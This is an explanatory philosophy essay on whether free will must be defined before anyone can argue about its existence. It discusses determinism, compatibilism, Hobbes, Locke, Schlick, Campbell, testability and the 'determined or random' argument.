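# Does free will need a definition before we can argue about whether it exists?

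## The demand for a definition

Free will is the traditional name for a significant kind of control that people seem to have over their choices and actions. Philosophers have argued for some two thousand years about what this control is, whether anybody has it, and whether anybody could have it in a world where earlier events cause later ones. The question matters in practice because people who blame a thief or thank a rescuer usually assume that person had this control. Some people hold that nobody can sensibly discuss whether free will exists until somebody has defined the term.

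Three friends are discussing Tom, who found a wallet in a taxi and kept it. Ines says that Tom could have given the wallet to the driver, and that of course people have free will. Paul says that nobody has it, because Tom's upbringing, his debts and the state of his brain that evening produced the choice, and Tom picked none of them. Ruth asks them both what would have to be true of Tom for him to have free will. Her question is fair because Ines is talking about what Tom was able to do and Paul about where the choice came from, and these may be different subjects.

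### The terms of the dispute

Paul's remark leans towards determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states this more exactly as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any moment, plus a complete statement of the laws, entails every truth about every later moment. In a row of dominoes, for example, once the first one tips, the spacing and the weights settle how the last one falls. In *The problem of free will and determinism*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, Matthew Van Cleave writes that if determinism is true, the big bang already settled that he would cook an omelet that morning.

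Determinism is stronger than the claim that every event has a cause. The earlier state of the world and the laws of nature leave an undetermined event open, but it may still have causes that make it likely. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing fixes when a given atom of americium, the radioactive metal in many smoke detectors, will decay. Yet physicists know the odds precisely, and half the atoms will have decayed in about 430 years. If Tom's choice was undetermined, his debts may still have made it 90 percent likely that he would keep the wallet. Some writers use "random" to mean only that an event is undetermined, and others use it to mean that nobody controls the event. The well-known argument that every choice must be either determined or random depends heavily on which meaning is used.

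Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Van Cleave contrasts doing what one wants with handing over one's wallet to a man with a gun, and a compatibilist will say that this difference remains whatever physicists discover about the laws of nature. The view goes back at least to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Free Will* (2002), he thought that earlier causes determine every human choice, but that an action is still up to you when it results from your own choice and no outside force compels it.

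Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Van Cleave gives a story in its favour. While you sleep, a neuroscientist implants in you a desire to collect stamps. You wake up and start collecting, feeling that it was your own idea. If the implanted desire made the collecting inevitable, an incompatibilist would say that you did not choose it freely, and would suspect that determinism puts everybody in the same position, with the distant past in place of the neuroscientist. Van Cleave says a compatibilist would answer that you did choose freely. This overgeneralizes, because some compatibilists also care about how a person came by her desires.

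Incompatibilists disagree about whether people have free will. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free will requires undetermined choices and that people have it. Its defenders often appeal to experience. If you hold up a finger and ask yourself whether to move it left or right, both options seem open. Free will scepticism is the view that nobody has free will. A sceptic can still ask Tom to return the wallet and can keep an eye on him in taxis. A sceptic also doesn't have to believe in determinism. Campbell, Mickelson and White (2023), in *A Companion to Free Will*, describe the philosopher Derk Pereboom as arguing that causes beyond our control rule out free will for ordinary human beings whether determinism is true or false.

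According to PhilPeople's *Free will* page, 59% of the 1,758 respondents to a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% towards libertarianism and 11% towards there being no free will. Only 2.5% thought the question too unclear to answer, so very few respondents think that Ruth's question stops the debate. But the survey did not ask which definition they had in mind, and people who found the question clear may still have understood it differently from one another.

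The debate over free will is heated mostly because of moral responsibility. In the sense that matters most here, a person is morally responsible for an action if she deserves blame for it when it is wrong, or praise for it when it goes beyond what others could reasonably expect of her. Tom's friends might scold him to make him hand in the next wallet, much as a parent scolds a toddler. But if he deserves the scolding in the sense of "basic desert", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Pereboom, he deserves it simply for what he did, even if it does no one any good. His friends might still have better reasons to forgive him. Many philosophers hold that people deserve blame in this basic sense only for what was up to them, and this is the main link between responsibility and free will.

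### Being able to do otherwise, and being the source

"Up to them" has two common meanings, which match the remarks that Ines and Paul made. Under the ability definition, free will is the ability to do otherwise than one does. In *Metaphysics*, Peter van Inwagen (2009) pictures Jane at a fork in the road of time, wondering whether to confess everything or go on deceiving people. She has free will on this occasion if she is able to take either branch. Under the source definition, having free will is being, in the right way, the origin of one's choices. Kevin Timpe, in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, illustrates both definitions with his drive to work. He drives freely under the ability definition only if he could also have freely chosen to cycle or skip work, and under the source definition only if he is the source of the choice and it does not ultimately derive from something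 outside him.

The definitions often agree about a case, and many philosophers think free will involves both conditions, but the definitions can also give different answers. Suppose you spend the evening at home with a book, unaware that the front door has jammed. You could not have gone out, yet staying in looks like your own doing. A defender of the ability definition can reply that you could still have *decided* to go out and rattled the handle. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published more elaborate cases to challenge the ability definition, and Campbell and colleagues credit them with much of the interest in source definitions since. Other cases suggest that having an alternative is not enough for free will. An eyelid twitch that might not have happened had an alternative in some sense, but nobody thinks it was free. Timpe observes that we can know what could have happened instead without knowing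 why the actual event happened.

Timpe's survey shows that compatibilists and incompatibilists do not divide neatly between these definitions. Van Cleave comes close to dividing them that way, since his compatibilists require only uncoerced, voluntary action and his incompatibilists require the ability to choose otherwise. But A. J. Ayer, a compatibilist, accepted that a free agent could have acted otherwise, and took this to mean, in part, that he would have acted otherwise if he had so chosen. An incompatibilist who uses the same words means that the agent could have acted otherwise even if the whole past had been exactly the same. The two sides also interpret source definitions differently. Frankfurt, also a compatibilist, located the source of a free choice in desires that the person wants to be moved by, while an incompatibilist requires that the chain of causes not lead back outside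 the person at all.

### Clarity, consistency and fit

Many others have made the same demand as Ruth. David Hume complained in 1748, in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, that after two thousand years the disputants ought at least to have agreed on the meaning of their terms. He reasoned that human minds are much alike, so a dispute about ordinary life could hardly last so long unless people attached different ideas to the same words. He thought "a few intelligible definitions" would have ended it. Hobbes, Locke and later Moritz Schlick made similar but harsher complaints. Van Cleave teaches students the general rule that anyone debating whether something exists must first be clear on how to define it, or the two sides will talk past each other.

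People who say this tend to want several things at once, and the demands are worth prising apart.

Clarity requires saying what the term means well enough that other people can tell which cases it covers. "Free will is the true independence of the soul" does this poorly. The phrase "could have done otherwise" also does it poorly on its own, though less obviously, for the reason Ayer and his opponents have just illustrated.

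Consistency requires that the meaning not contradict itself. The phrase "the largest whole number" is clear, but no such number can exist, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. A definition of free will would fail in the same way if it required choices to result entirely from a person's character and also not to depend on it at all.

Fit is the demand that the meaning be compatible with what we know about causes and chance. We can't test this by reflecting on the words alone. A perpetual motion machine, which runs forever and does useful work with no supply of energy, can easily be defined without contradiction, but physics rules it out. Aristotle gives another example in the *Posterior Analytics*, the goat-stag. A person can know what the name means even though no such animal exists.

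A definition of free will can be in the same position. Under the strict ability definition, a person chooses freely only if she could have chosen otherwise with everything up to that moment held fixed. This definition is clear and consistent, but whether anyone meets it depends on what the world is like. If determinism is true, nobody ever has, because the same past and the same laws always give the same choice. If determinism is false, somebody may have, though undetermined events among subatomic particles would not by themselves show that any human choice is undetermined.

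Fit also falls short of existence. A direct train from Edinburgh to Reykjavik would break no law of nature, and no railway runs one.

There is a strong reason not to require fit, the condition that the world could contain what a definition describes, before the debate starts. Sceptics who think free will is impossible would lose automatically, since any definition that supported them would count as a bad one. "There are no perpetual motion machines" is true and useful because the phrase "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning, even though nothing in nature matches it. However, a misfit is sometimes a sign that the definition is wrong. If "solid" is defined as "containing no empty space", physics shows that no table is solid, and most people would drop the definition rather than stop calling tables solid. Much of the quarrel between compatibilists and sceptics is about which of these cases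 free will resembles, and requiring fit at the outset answers that question without argument. Clarity and consistency seem reasonable conditions for starting the debate, but fit seems to be part of what people are arguing about.

### How much must come first

The claim that definition must come before debate has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, nobody may count any evidence for or against free will until there are necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Every instance must meet a necessary condition, and anything that meets a sufficient condition is an instance. Being a plane figure with exactly three straight sides is both necessary and sufficient for being a triangle. In the weak form, the disputants need only know what would count for or against free will. Ines meets only the weak requirement if she has no full definition but would withdraw her claim about Tom on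 learning that a hypnotist had planted his decision, and would hold it more firmly on learning that he had stood by the taxi for ten minutes changing his mind.

Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas offer precedents for the weak form. In another part of the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle has us ask whether a centaur or a god exists, and ask what it is only after learning that it does. Aquinas relied on the same order in *Whether it can be demonstrated that God exists*, where an objector argued that a demonstration must start from a thing's essence and that nobody knows God's essence. Aquinas replied that a proof of existence needs only the meaning of the word, because we ask what a thing is after we ask whether it exists. This does not quite refute the strong form, since a defender could say that she is asking for conditions for applying the *word*, and that Aquinas himself required a meaning. But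 it does count against requiring a complete account of what free will is before looking for it.

A lecture by Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, shows how the two strengths get mixed together in practice. Sanger read it to Ohio State undergraduates in spring 1998 and, according to his *LarrysText*, later uploaded the whole course to the wiki. The lecture became one of Wikipedia's earliest pages, *FreeWillAndDeterminism*, and survives in Reagle's *Wikipedia 10K redux*, a reconstruction of roughly the site's first six weeks. Sanger tells the students that nobody can find out whether people have free will without first working out what it would be. He then breaks his own rule to show them what goes wrong. He sets out the argument that every event is causally determined and choices are events, so no choice is free. He considers the libertarian reply, finds that it makes responsibility rest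 on chance, and attributes the confusion to having skipped the definition.

Sanger first defines determinism as the doctrine that free will does not exist because every event is causally determined. This definition makes it contradictory to believe in both free will and a fully determined world, which is the position Sanger goes on to defend. His second definition, in terms of what a perfect predictor could foresee, avoids this problem. Campbell and colleagues warn more generally that philosophers often regard a working definition of free will as begging the question, even when another philosopher offers it as neutral.

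Sanger rejects "could have done otherwise" as a definition of free will because it is unclear. He also rejects "without compulsion", because insanity and early childhood limit people's freedom even when nobody else is compelling them. He proposes that a choice is free if and only if it results from a decision process that is not constrained by sufficient immaturity or impairment. "If and only if" is the language of necessary and sufficient conditions, so this looks like the strong form. But "sufficient" is vague. Sanger says that a couple of beers probably leave a choice free and a six-pack in half an hour probably does not, but that some cases in between are impossible to decide. He readily accepts this because he thinks the concept of free will is vague in the same places. Under a strict reading of the strong form, he would not yet be entitled to conclude that free will and determinism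 are compatible.

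## Four charges against the term: meaningless, ambiguous, vague, contradictory

Sanger was content to leave the concept of free will vague, but critics also call the term meaningless, ambiguous or contradictory. People often use these words interchangeably, and then ask for a change that would not fix the problem they found.

A term is meaningless if nothing would count as its applying to something or failing to apply to it. Suppose a stranger asks whether your bicycle is glorn, and nobody has ever given that word a use. You can't answer yes or no, and examining the bicycle won't help. The stranger has to give the word a meaning or stop using it.

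A term is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings. If a committee chair announces "bimonthly" meetings, some members may come twice a month and others every second month. Both meanings are clear, so the chair only has to say which one she meant.

A term is vague if it leaves borderline cases that no further facts would settle. You can know a man's height to the millimetre and still not know whether to call him tall. Usually this does no harm, because a man of two metres is tall wherever anyone draws the line. When an exact line matters, people choose one, as fairground operators do when they set a minimum height for a ride.

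A term is contradictory if it sets conditions that nothing could meet all at once. One example is the description of a barber, himself a man of the village, who shaves every village man who doesn't shave himself and no village man who does. If he shaves himself, he breaks the second condition, and if he doesn't, he breaks the first. So there is no such barber. We had to understand the description to work this out, so it has a meaning, just as "perpetual motion machine" does. To describe a barber who could exist, we would have to give up one of the conditions.

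The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that philosophers typically understand free will as "the kind and degree of control" that people need in order to deserve blame or praise. The word "kind" can make the term ambiguous, since Ines and Paul may have had two kinds of control in mind. The word "degree" makes it vague, as with Sanger's drinker. If Ruth is worried about the kind of control, learning how many beers are too many won't help her. The best-known charge of contradiction comes from Galen Strawson. *'Ultimate Responsibility' without causa sui* (Buchheim 2021) explains his argument that nobody could be ultimately responsible for the moral quality of an action.

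Vagueness is probably the least serious of these faults. Physicists explained light without first deciding where light stops and heat radiation starts, and once they had the explanation, the boundary no longer interested them. The philosopher Moritz Schlick used this example in *What is the aim of ethics?* (1939) to suggest that "good" might not need a sharp boundary either. The same could be true of free will. Meaninglessness is far more serious, because if the term is meaningless, Ines and Paul have nothing to argue about.

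### Hobbes and Locke

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), distinguishes error from absurdity. A man who sees clouds and expects rain is in error if it stays dry, but it could have rained. A round quadrangle is impossible, so Hobbes says that a man who talks about one is not in error, but that his words are "without meaning". He puts "a free-will" on the same list as the round quadrangle and "immaterial substances".

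Hobbes's reason is that he accepts only one sense of "free", which is not being hindered by opposition. A stream is free when nothing dams it, and a prisoner is not free. But a will does not travel anywhere, so on this definition nothing could get in its way. Hobbes accepted "I can do if I will" but said that "I can will if I will" was "an absurd speech", in a line that Russell (2010) places at the head of *The Free Will Problem*.

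Hobbes blamed absurdity mainly on philosophers who, unlike geometers, do not begin from definitions. He recognized two sorts of empty name: new words that nobody has explained, like "glorn", and combinations of names whose meanings conflict, like "round quadrangle". Grouping these together is a mistake, as the barber example illustrates. We know that no quadrangle is round because we understand both words. If a free will were like a round quadrangle, we should conclude that there are no free wills, which would answer the question of existence that Hobbes wanted to reject.

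Hobbes's verdict also depends on his definition of "free". Somebody who uses the word to mean "able to choose otherwise" has not joined two conflicting terms, whatever else may be wrong with the idea. Hobbes himself gives the phrase "free will" a meaning in a later chapter of *Leviathan*, where he says it refers to the liberty of the man, who finds nothing to stop him from doing what he has the will to do.

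John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that asking whether a man's will is free makes as little sense as asking whether his sleep is swift or his virtue square. Sleep doesn't move, so it is neither swift nor slow. Locke held that freedom and the will are both powers of a person, and that one power can't have another, so we can ask whether a person is free but not whether the will is. Similarly, a singer may be able to dance, but her ability to sing can't dance.

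The lecture notes *Locke, Essay II.xxi* give Locke's definition of acting freely, which has two conditions. A person does something freely if her willing it is enough to make it happen, and if her willing the opposite would have been enough to prevent it. A tennis ball is never free, because it wills nothing. A man who stays in a locked room because he likes it there stays voluntarily but not freely, since he could not leave if he wanted to. For willing itself to be free under this definition, a person would have to be able to will by first willing to will, and that earlier act would need another before it, without end. She would also have to be able to refrain from willing altogether, which nobody facing an option can do, since putting off the decision is also something she wills.

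Locke's complaint about the noun is correct, but we can meet it by asking whether Tom is free instead of whether his will is free, a question Locke thought had an answer. His regress argument is harder to assess because it relies on freedom meaning that one does what one wills. A libertarian who says that Tom was free to choose otherwise means that another choice was open to him with the whole past as it was, not that he could have chosen by first choosing to choose. She may be wrong about Tom, but Locke's argument does not show that her claim is meaningless.

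Locke was not satisfied with his first account either. In later editions of the *Essay* he added that people can hold back from acting on a desire while they examine whether acting on it would really make them happy. He thought this power was the source of what people improperly call free will, and that a person could justly be punished for failing to use it. Tom, for example, could have put the wallet down on the seat and thought for a minute about its owner. So even Locke, who had compared asking whether the will is free to asking whether sleep is swift, came to think that people who used the phrase were referring to a real power.

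### Schlick's pseudo-problem

Schlick was a leading figure in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics. Several of them held the verification principle, which says roughly that a statement about the world is meaningful only if some possible observation could verify it. They called a question a pseudo-problem if it arose from muddled language and would disappear once the language was clarified. Schlick opened one chapter of *Problems of Ethics*, published in German in 1930, with a section headed "The Pseudo-Problem of Freedom of the Will". He thought it "one of the greatest scandals of philosophy" that people were still writing about it.

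Bonicalzi (2024), in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?*, reconstructs Schlick's chapter, which starts from the argument he wants to dissolve. According to that argument, if determinism is true, a person's character and motives make each of her decisions inevitable. She has no control over her motives, which come from outside, or over her character, which comes from inborn tendencies and upbringing. Responsibility requires freedom, and freedom means exemption from causes, so she is not responsible for what she does.

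Schlick thinks this argument confuses two meanings of "law". A parliament's laws set out what people must do, and they carry penalties because some people want to do something else. Laws of nature only describe what always happens, so astronomers' equations don't force the planets to keep to their orbits. The laws of psychology likewise describe how people come to want things and act on what they want.

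The encyclopedia article *Schlick, Moritz* quotes Schlick as saying that compulsion "occurs where a man is prevented from realizing his natural desires". The law by which a man's desires arise, he argues, can't prevent him from fulfilling them. People who hear that a law of nature holds "necessarily" imagine something pushing, but the word means only that the law has no exceptions. Freedom is therefore the opposite of compulsion, not of causation, whose opposite is chance. A person is free when nothing stops her from acting on her desires.

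Schlick still has to show that responsibility needs no more freedom than this. He says punishment educates people by giving the offender a motive not to repeat the act and others a motive not to copy it, and that a civilized society can't justify it by the wish for revenge. When we ask who is responsible, we are asking whose motives we would have to influence. We don't hold responsible the great-grandparent from whom the offender inherited a vicious streak, because nobody can measure that contribution and the great-grandparent is usually out of reach. We excuse people with severe mental disorders because threats and promises would not change their conduct. When one man forces another to commit a crime, we blame the one who made the threat because we want to change his behaviour.

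Schlick agrees that people feel they could have done something else, and that this feeling is accurate. He says it amounts to knowing that they would have acted differently if they had wanted to, and a determinist can agree with that. He also argues that responsibility would make no sense without causes, since a penalty could not influence choices that nothing influences. That argument belongs with the claim that every choice is either determined or random.

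Schlick's label is misleading. He claims that his opponents have confused two meanings of "law" and two meanings of "freedom", which is a charge of ambiguity and doesn't show that "free will" is like "glorn". He resolves the ambiguity by choosing a meaning, and the question then has an answer. In the Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell's summary, "Have we free will?" becomes "Can we translate our desires into action?", and the answer is that sometimes we can and sometimes we can't. Bonicalzi observes that Schlick's solution closely resembles Hume's and that van Inwagen counts him among the compatibilists, who hold a position in the debate that Schlick hoped to close.

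### Campbell's reply

Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, begins with the verification principle. He says that even its supporters had by then come to treat it as a convenient rule of method rather than a truth, so nobody could still use it to dismiss whole families of questions as nonsense. Anyone who thinks a particular problem is meaningless has to examine that problem and show it. The principle had run into trouble because no number of observations can verify a law that covers every time and place, so it would make the laws of nature meaningless along with metaphysics. Bonicalzi explains that Schlick responded by treating laws of nature as rules from which scientists derive particular statements that they can check.

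This removes a general reason to expect free will to be a pseudo-problem, but it does not refute the chapter, whose points about law and compulsion don't depend on the principle. Campbell accepts the difference between laws that describe and laws that prescribe, but he denies that confusing them leads people to think freedom requires a break in the chain of causes. He says they think so because an unbroken chain seems to mean that nobody could ever have acted otherwise, and it seems wrong to blame people for what they could not help. Someone who understands that the laws of nature don't give orders can still be troubled by this.

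He then tests Schlick's account of responsibility against how people actually use the word. This is a fair test because Schlick claimed to be describing ordinary usage.

If a dog steals its master's lunch, punishing it may well improve its motives. So if being morally responsible means only that punishment can improve one's motives, the dog is morally responsible, which nobody believes.

Historians often hold the dead responsible, and we can't improve the motives of the dead. Campbell considers the reply that a person is responsible if punishment *could in principle* affect his motives, whether or not anyone is in a position to punish him. He doesn't think Schlick can say this, because the point of Schlick's theory is that responsibility matters to us as a means of controlling future conduct. Bonicalzi doesn't find this objection particularly persuasive. She argues that Schlick requires only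 that one could in theory identify the person in whom the causes of the act came together, much as his idea of meaning required only that observation could in theory verify a statement.

When an offender had a terrible childhood, people tend to say that he deserves more pity than blame. On Schlick's account this makes sense only if a bad upbringing makes a man harder to educate, and Campbell sees no reason to think that it does. Campbell also describes a sincere, muddle-headed citizen who endangers the public because he believes it is his duty, and who suffers greatly for it. We might well want to "punish" him in Schlick's educational sense, but we would not think him wicked.

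The dog is Campbell's best case, and Bonicalzi's defence doesn't help Schlick with it, since people can train dogs in practice as well as in theory. But Campbell's explanation of why we excuse the dog is less convincing. He says we think its action was just a link in a continuous chain of causes, so it couldn't help it. A compatibilist can say instead that we excuse the dog because it has no idea that taking the chops is wrong. Schlick's definition of responsibility is too wide on either explanation, but only Campbell's implies that responsible people must be exempt from causation. The case of the bad childhood is weaker, because Campbell offers no evidence that such offenders are as easy to influence as anyone else, and a defender of Schlick could deny that they are.

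Ayer, like G. E. Moore and C. L. Stevenson, reads "could have acted otherwise" as "could have acted otherwise if he had so chosen", and Campbell does better against this reading. It works well enough for some excuses. If a man promises to meet you at two o'clock and breaks his leg at one, you don't blame him, because he could not have come even if he had chosen to. But when a man who is able to speak tells a lie, nobody doubts that he could have told the truth if he had chosen to. People can still ask whether he could have acted otherwise, and whether he was to blame may depend on the answer. Campbell concludes that they are asking whether he could have *chosen* otherwise, with no "if" attached.

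He admits that people who have never thought much about science or religion may mean only the version with the "if", since they think of obstacles like a broken leg. He takes this to show that their usage is worth little on such a question. That is a large concession in an argument that appeals to ordinary usage, and it suggests that both of the meanings that divide Ayer from his opponents are in use. Campbell defends one and Schlick the other.

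Campbell also suspected that philosophers reason backwards, inferring that moral responsibility can't require freedom from causes because they are sure that responsibility is real and that such freedom is not. He thought they should first work out what responsibility requires and then ask whether anybody meets those requirements. Choosing a definition so that free will turns out to exist provides no evidence that it does.

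### What makes a claim testable

The verification principle failed as a test of meaning, but it rests on a sensible idea. If two people disagree about whether a thing exists, it is reasonable to ask what each would expect to see if he were right. An observation bears on a claim only if it is more likely, or less likely, if the claim is true than if it is false. A footprint in a flower bed is evidence of a burglar because one is more likely to be there if a burglar came than if nobody did. Wet grass on a rainy night is no evidence either way, because the rain would have wet it whether or not a burglar came.

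The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial, and a rule of probability theory gives the effect of evidence on them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

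As an invented example, suppose that "people have free will" has two readings, A and B, and that an experiment might produce result E. The probability of E is 0.9 if people have free will on reading A, 0.1 if they have it on reading B, and 0.5 if there is no free will.

On reading A the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, so someone who began at even odds should raise the probability of free will to about 64 percent. On reading B the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2, so the same person should lower it to about 17 percent. A hearer who does not know which reading the speaker intends, and who gives each equal weight, has to average 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the ratio is exactly 1, and E gives her no evidence for or against free will until someone specifies the reading.

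The balance is exact because she gives the readings equal weight. If she gave reading A three quarters of the weight, the average would be 0.7 and the ratio 1.4. The practical danger is that two people won't notice they have different readings in mind. After seeing E, one becomes more confident that there is free will and the other less confident, and each thinks the other can't reason.

The calculation is simplified because it uses 0.5 as the probability of E without free will on either reading. A world without free will on reading A might still have it on reading B, and vice versa. If there are three equally likely sorts of world, with only A, only B, or neither, then the probability of E without A is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.3. The ratio for A then rises from 1.8 to 3, and the ratio for B falls from 0.2 to about 0.14. E still supports free will on reading A and counts against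 it on reading B.

In some cases, though, nobody needs a definition. If E had a probability of 0.9 on both readings and 0.5 without free will, the ratio would be 1.8 whichever reading people used. Or suppose a man in the room below turns a crank that drags Tom about while Tom struggles to go the other way. Ines and Paul can agree that Tom is not moving freely. In a lecture that Bonicalzi quotes, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a harder case, in which the walker goes exactly where the man with the crank wants, feels no tug, and says, when asked, that of course he was free. He did what he wanted, so he meets Schlick's definition of freedom, or comes close, but somebody else was the origin of his movements. In this case, a disagreement about the definition becomes a disagreement about whether he was free.

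Someone has to supply the probabilities as well as the definition. "People have free will" doesn't make any brain recording likely or unlikely until we add assumptions, such as when decisions occur and what they look like in a brain. The philosopher Elliott Sober has proposed a criterion of testability that compares rival claims in roughly this way. Lutz (2010), in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability*, objects that its limits on the added assumptions are too weak, so that almost any theory passes. For example, if we may assume that glorn bicycles usually squeak, then a squeak becomes evidence that yours is glorn. So likelihoods can't tell us whether a term means anything. They help only people who already know roughly what they are talking about and have independent reasons for their assumptions.

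### Whether "unfalsifiable" is a fault of the concept

Kirsch and Hyland (2017), in *Methodological Determinism and the Free Will Hypothesis*, argue that no possible observation could falsify the proposition that free will determines behaviour, and that it is therefore metaphysical and not a scientific hypothesis. This charge is less damaging than meaninglessness, because people can understand a claim that is unfalsifiable. Everybody understands "Somewhere in the universe there is a planet with purple seas", which is unfalsifiable in practice because no search would ever be complete. Strict falsification also doesn't suit claims about chance. A fair coin could produce any run of heads, so no run can strictly falsify the claim that a coin is fair, though a long run is very strong evidence against it, as measured by a likelihood ratio.

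Whether free will is unfalsifiable also depends on how it is defined. Northcott (2019), in *Free will is not a testable hypothesis*, starts from the incompatibilist idea that people have some capacity to influence the world independently of earlier physical causes. To verify this, he argues, scientists would have to show that no earlier brain events fully determined a decision. Scientists can sometimes show that a cause is absent, as they did for the MMR vaccine and autism, partly by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children. But there can be no control group of people without brain events, and nobody can isolate a living, deciding brain as they can a radioactive atom. An unexplained decision might have a cause that nobody has found yet.

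He thinks the best possible falsifying evidence would be perfect prediction, from brain activity, of what people will do before they report having decided. Existing experiments fall far short of that, but such evidence would seriously threaten some libertarian theories. Robert Nozick and Robert Kane hold, roughly, that reasons of the right sort cause free choices without determining them. If scientists could predict every choice from a brain signal that had nothing to do with the person's reasons, those reasons would seem to play no part in causing the choices.

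Theories of agent causation, which say that the person herself causes the choice and no event or state in her does, are harder to test. Two of their defenders, Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke, concede that no observation could distinguish a world where people cause undetermined choices in this way from one where the same choices are merely undetermined. The likelihood ratio between those two worlds is 1 whatever anyone observes. Derk Pereboom disagrees. He thinks it would be an incredible coincidence if free choices always fit the frequencies that physical laws predict, so he counts the lack of any observed mismatch as evidence against agent causation. Northcott replies that this depends on what pattern we should expect free choices to show, and that the two sides disagree about that.

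O'Connor and Clarke's concession covers only part of what they believe. They also hold that free choices are undetermined, and Northcott allows that perfect prediction might count even against agent causation for that reason. Northcott's conclusion that free will is not a testable hypothesis is about what investigators can settle now and in the near future. He requires evidence strong enough to decide the matter between people with different background assumptions, which is a high standard because evidence can shift the odds without meeting it. Even by that standard, the difficulty is in testing the incompatibilist's claim, because if free will is what Schlick said it was, a locked door is enough to show that somebody lacks it on a particular occasion.

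## The argument that every choice is either determined or random

Some people think they can show that nobody has free will without running an experiment or agreeing on a definition first. Their argument goes like this:

1. Every choice is either determined or undetermined.
2. A determined choice is not free.
3. An undetermined choice is random, and so it is not free.
4. Therefore no choice is free.

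The conclusion follows from the premises because there are only two cases, and neither includes a free choice. The state of the world that evening and the laws of nature may have left Tom only one thing to do, in which case he could not help keeping the wallet. Or they may have left both courses open, in which case nothing settled that he would keep it, and his keeping it was a sort of accident in his head. People often shorten this argument to the slogan that every choice is either determined or random.

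The argument does not depend on whether determinism is true. If it works, no discovery in physics or neuroscience could show that we have free will, because the term would be contradictory, like "the largest whole number". Van Inwagen's *Thinking about Free Will* (2017) reports that the English philosopher C. D. Broad believed this about free action.

### Hobart and Smart

The complaint about undetermined choices is older than the full argument. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a determinist, dismissed the idea of a will that chooses without motives as what Leibniz had called "the blind chance of the Epicureans", in a passage quoted in lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame. The Epicureans were an ancient school who thought that atoms sometimes swerve without a cause. Peped's web article *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) explains that van Inwagen called the complaint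 the *Mind* argument because the British journal *Mind* published so many versions of it in the twentieth century.

One of the best-known versions is in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* by Hobart (1934), a pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller. Hobart starts from self-blame. People who say "How selfish of me!" or "How thoughtless!" trace the act to something bad in their character, so blame assumes that the act came from what the person was like. But an act of will that nothing determined did not come from what the person was like, or from anything he cared about. Hobart compares it to a person's legs suddenly carrying him off somewhere he did not prefer to go. A libertarian wants to call a man good because of his brave free act, but her theory implies that the act did not come from his goodness.

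Hobart imagines that you are alone in a room with £1,000 that belongs to somebody else, and nobody would know if you took it. You are not insulted if a friend predicts that you will leave it on the table, but you may well be if he says that you are a free being and he has no idea what you will do.

The case is persuasive, but Hobart treats an undetermined act as one with no source at all, "born at the moment, of nothing". If Tom's debts made it 90 percent likely that he would keep the wallet, his keeping it was undetermined but still had a source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* points out that the idea of causes that only raise probabilities did not become popular until the twentieth century, so Hobart's assumption was natural. He also has a partial answer, because he claims only that an act is not the person's own *so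 far as* it is undetermined, and he could say that the remaining 10 percent belongs to the demon.

In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1961) tried to define determinism and pure chance so that there is no third possibility. He imagines a superhuman calculator that is given all the laws of nature and as precise a description as it needs of the world at some earlier time. Determinism is true if the calculator could predict every later event. There is some pure chance in the world if there are events it could not predict, however much information it had about the past. Libertarians want choices that are neither determined nor a matter of pure chance, and Smart concludes that there is no such thing.

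Predicting everything in a determined world would take a superhuman calculator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny differences grow so fast that no finite predictor inside the world could keep up, even if everything were determined. Our inability to forecast the weather a year ahead therefore does not show that the weather involves any chance.

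Neither man concluded that nobody is free, because both were compatibilists, who reject the premise that a determined choice is not free. Hobart thought that "I produce my volitions" and "my volitions are produced by me" state the same fact, and he called determinism "free will expressed in the passive voice". He took the problem with undetermined choices as a reason to think that free will requires determinism, at least in the choices that are free. A sceptic combines Hobart's objection to chance with the incompatibilist's objection to determinism and concludes that nobody is free, which Hobart himself would have thought absurd.

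Gary Watson, introducing the 1982 anthology *Free Will*, gives one reason to doubt that determinism would make everybody helpless. He says he is able to take his clothes off because they aren't glued on, he is awake, and nobody will stop him. If he belonged to a nudist club and the members complained that he had stayed dressed at dinner, it would be a joke to defend him by citing determinism. An incompatibilist can answer that it is a joke only because nobody has produced the deterministic explanation. If someone showed that Watson had a phobia of exposing himself, the members would doubt that he could have undressed. Watson is not convinced, since it is far from clear that explanations by phobia are strictly deterministic, or that we excuse people because the explanations are deterministic. The main argument that determinism would make everybody helpless is that our acts would follow from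 the laws of nature and a past that nobody can change. That argument depends on what "able" means, and compatibilists have their own definitions.

### Two senses of "random"

Smart's definitions leave no third case, but only because he uses "pure chance" to mean simply "not determined". Outside philosophy, something that happens by pure chance is something nobody controls. "Random" has the same two meanings, and an event can be outside anyone's control without being undetermined. For example, a lottery machine may be completely deterministic, with each ball's path fixed by the last collision, even though nobody controls which ball comes out. Libertarians and their critics disagree about whether an event can be undetermined and still be under someone's control.

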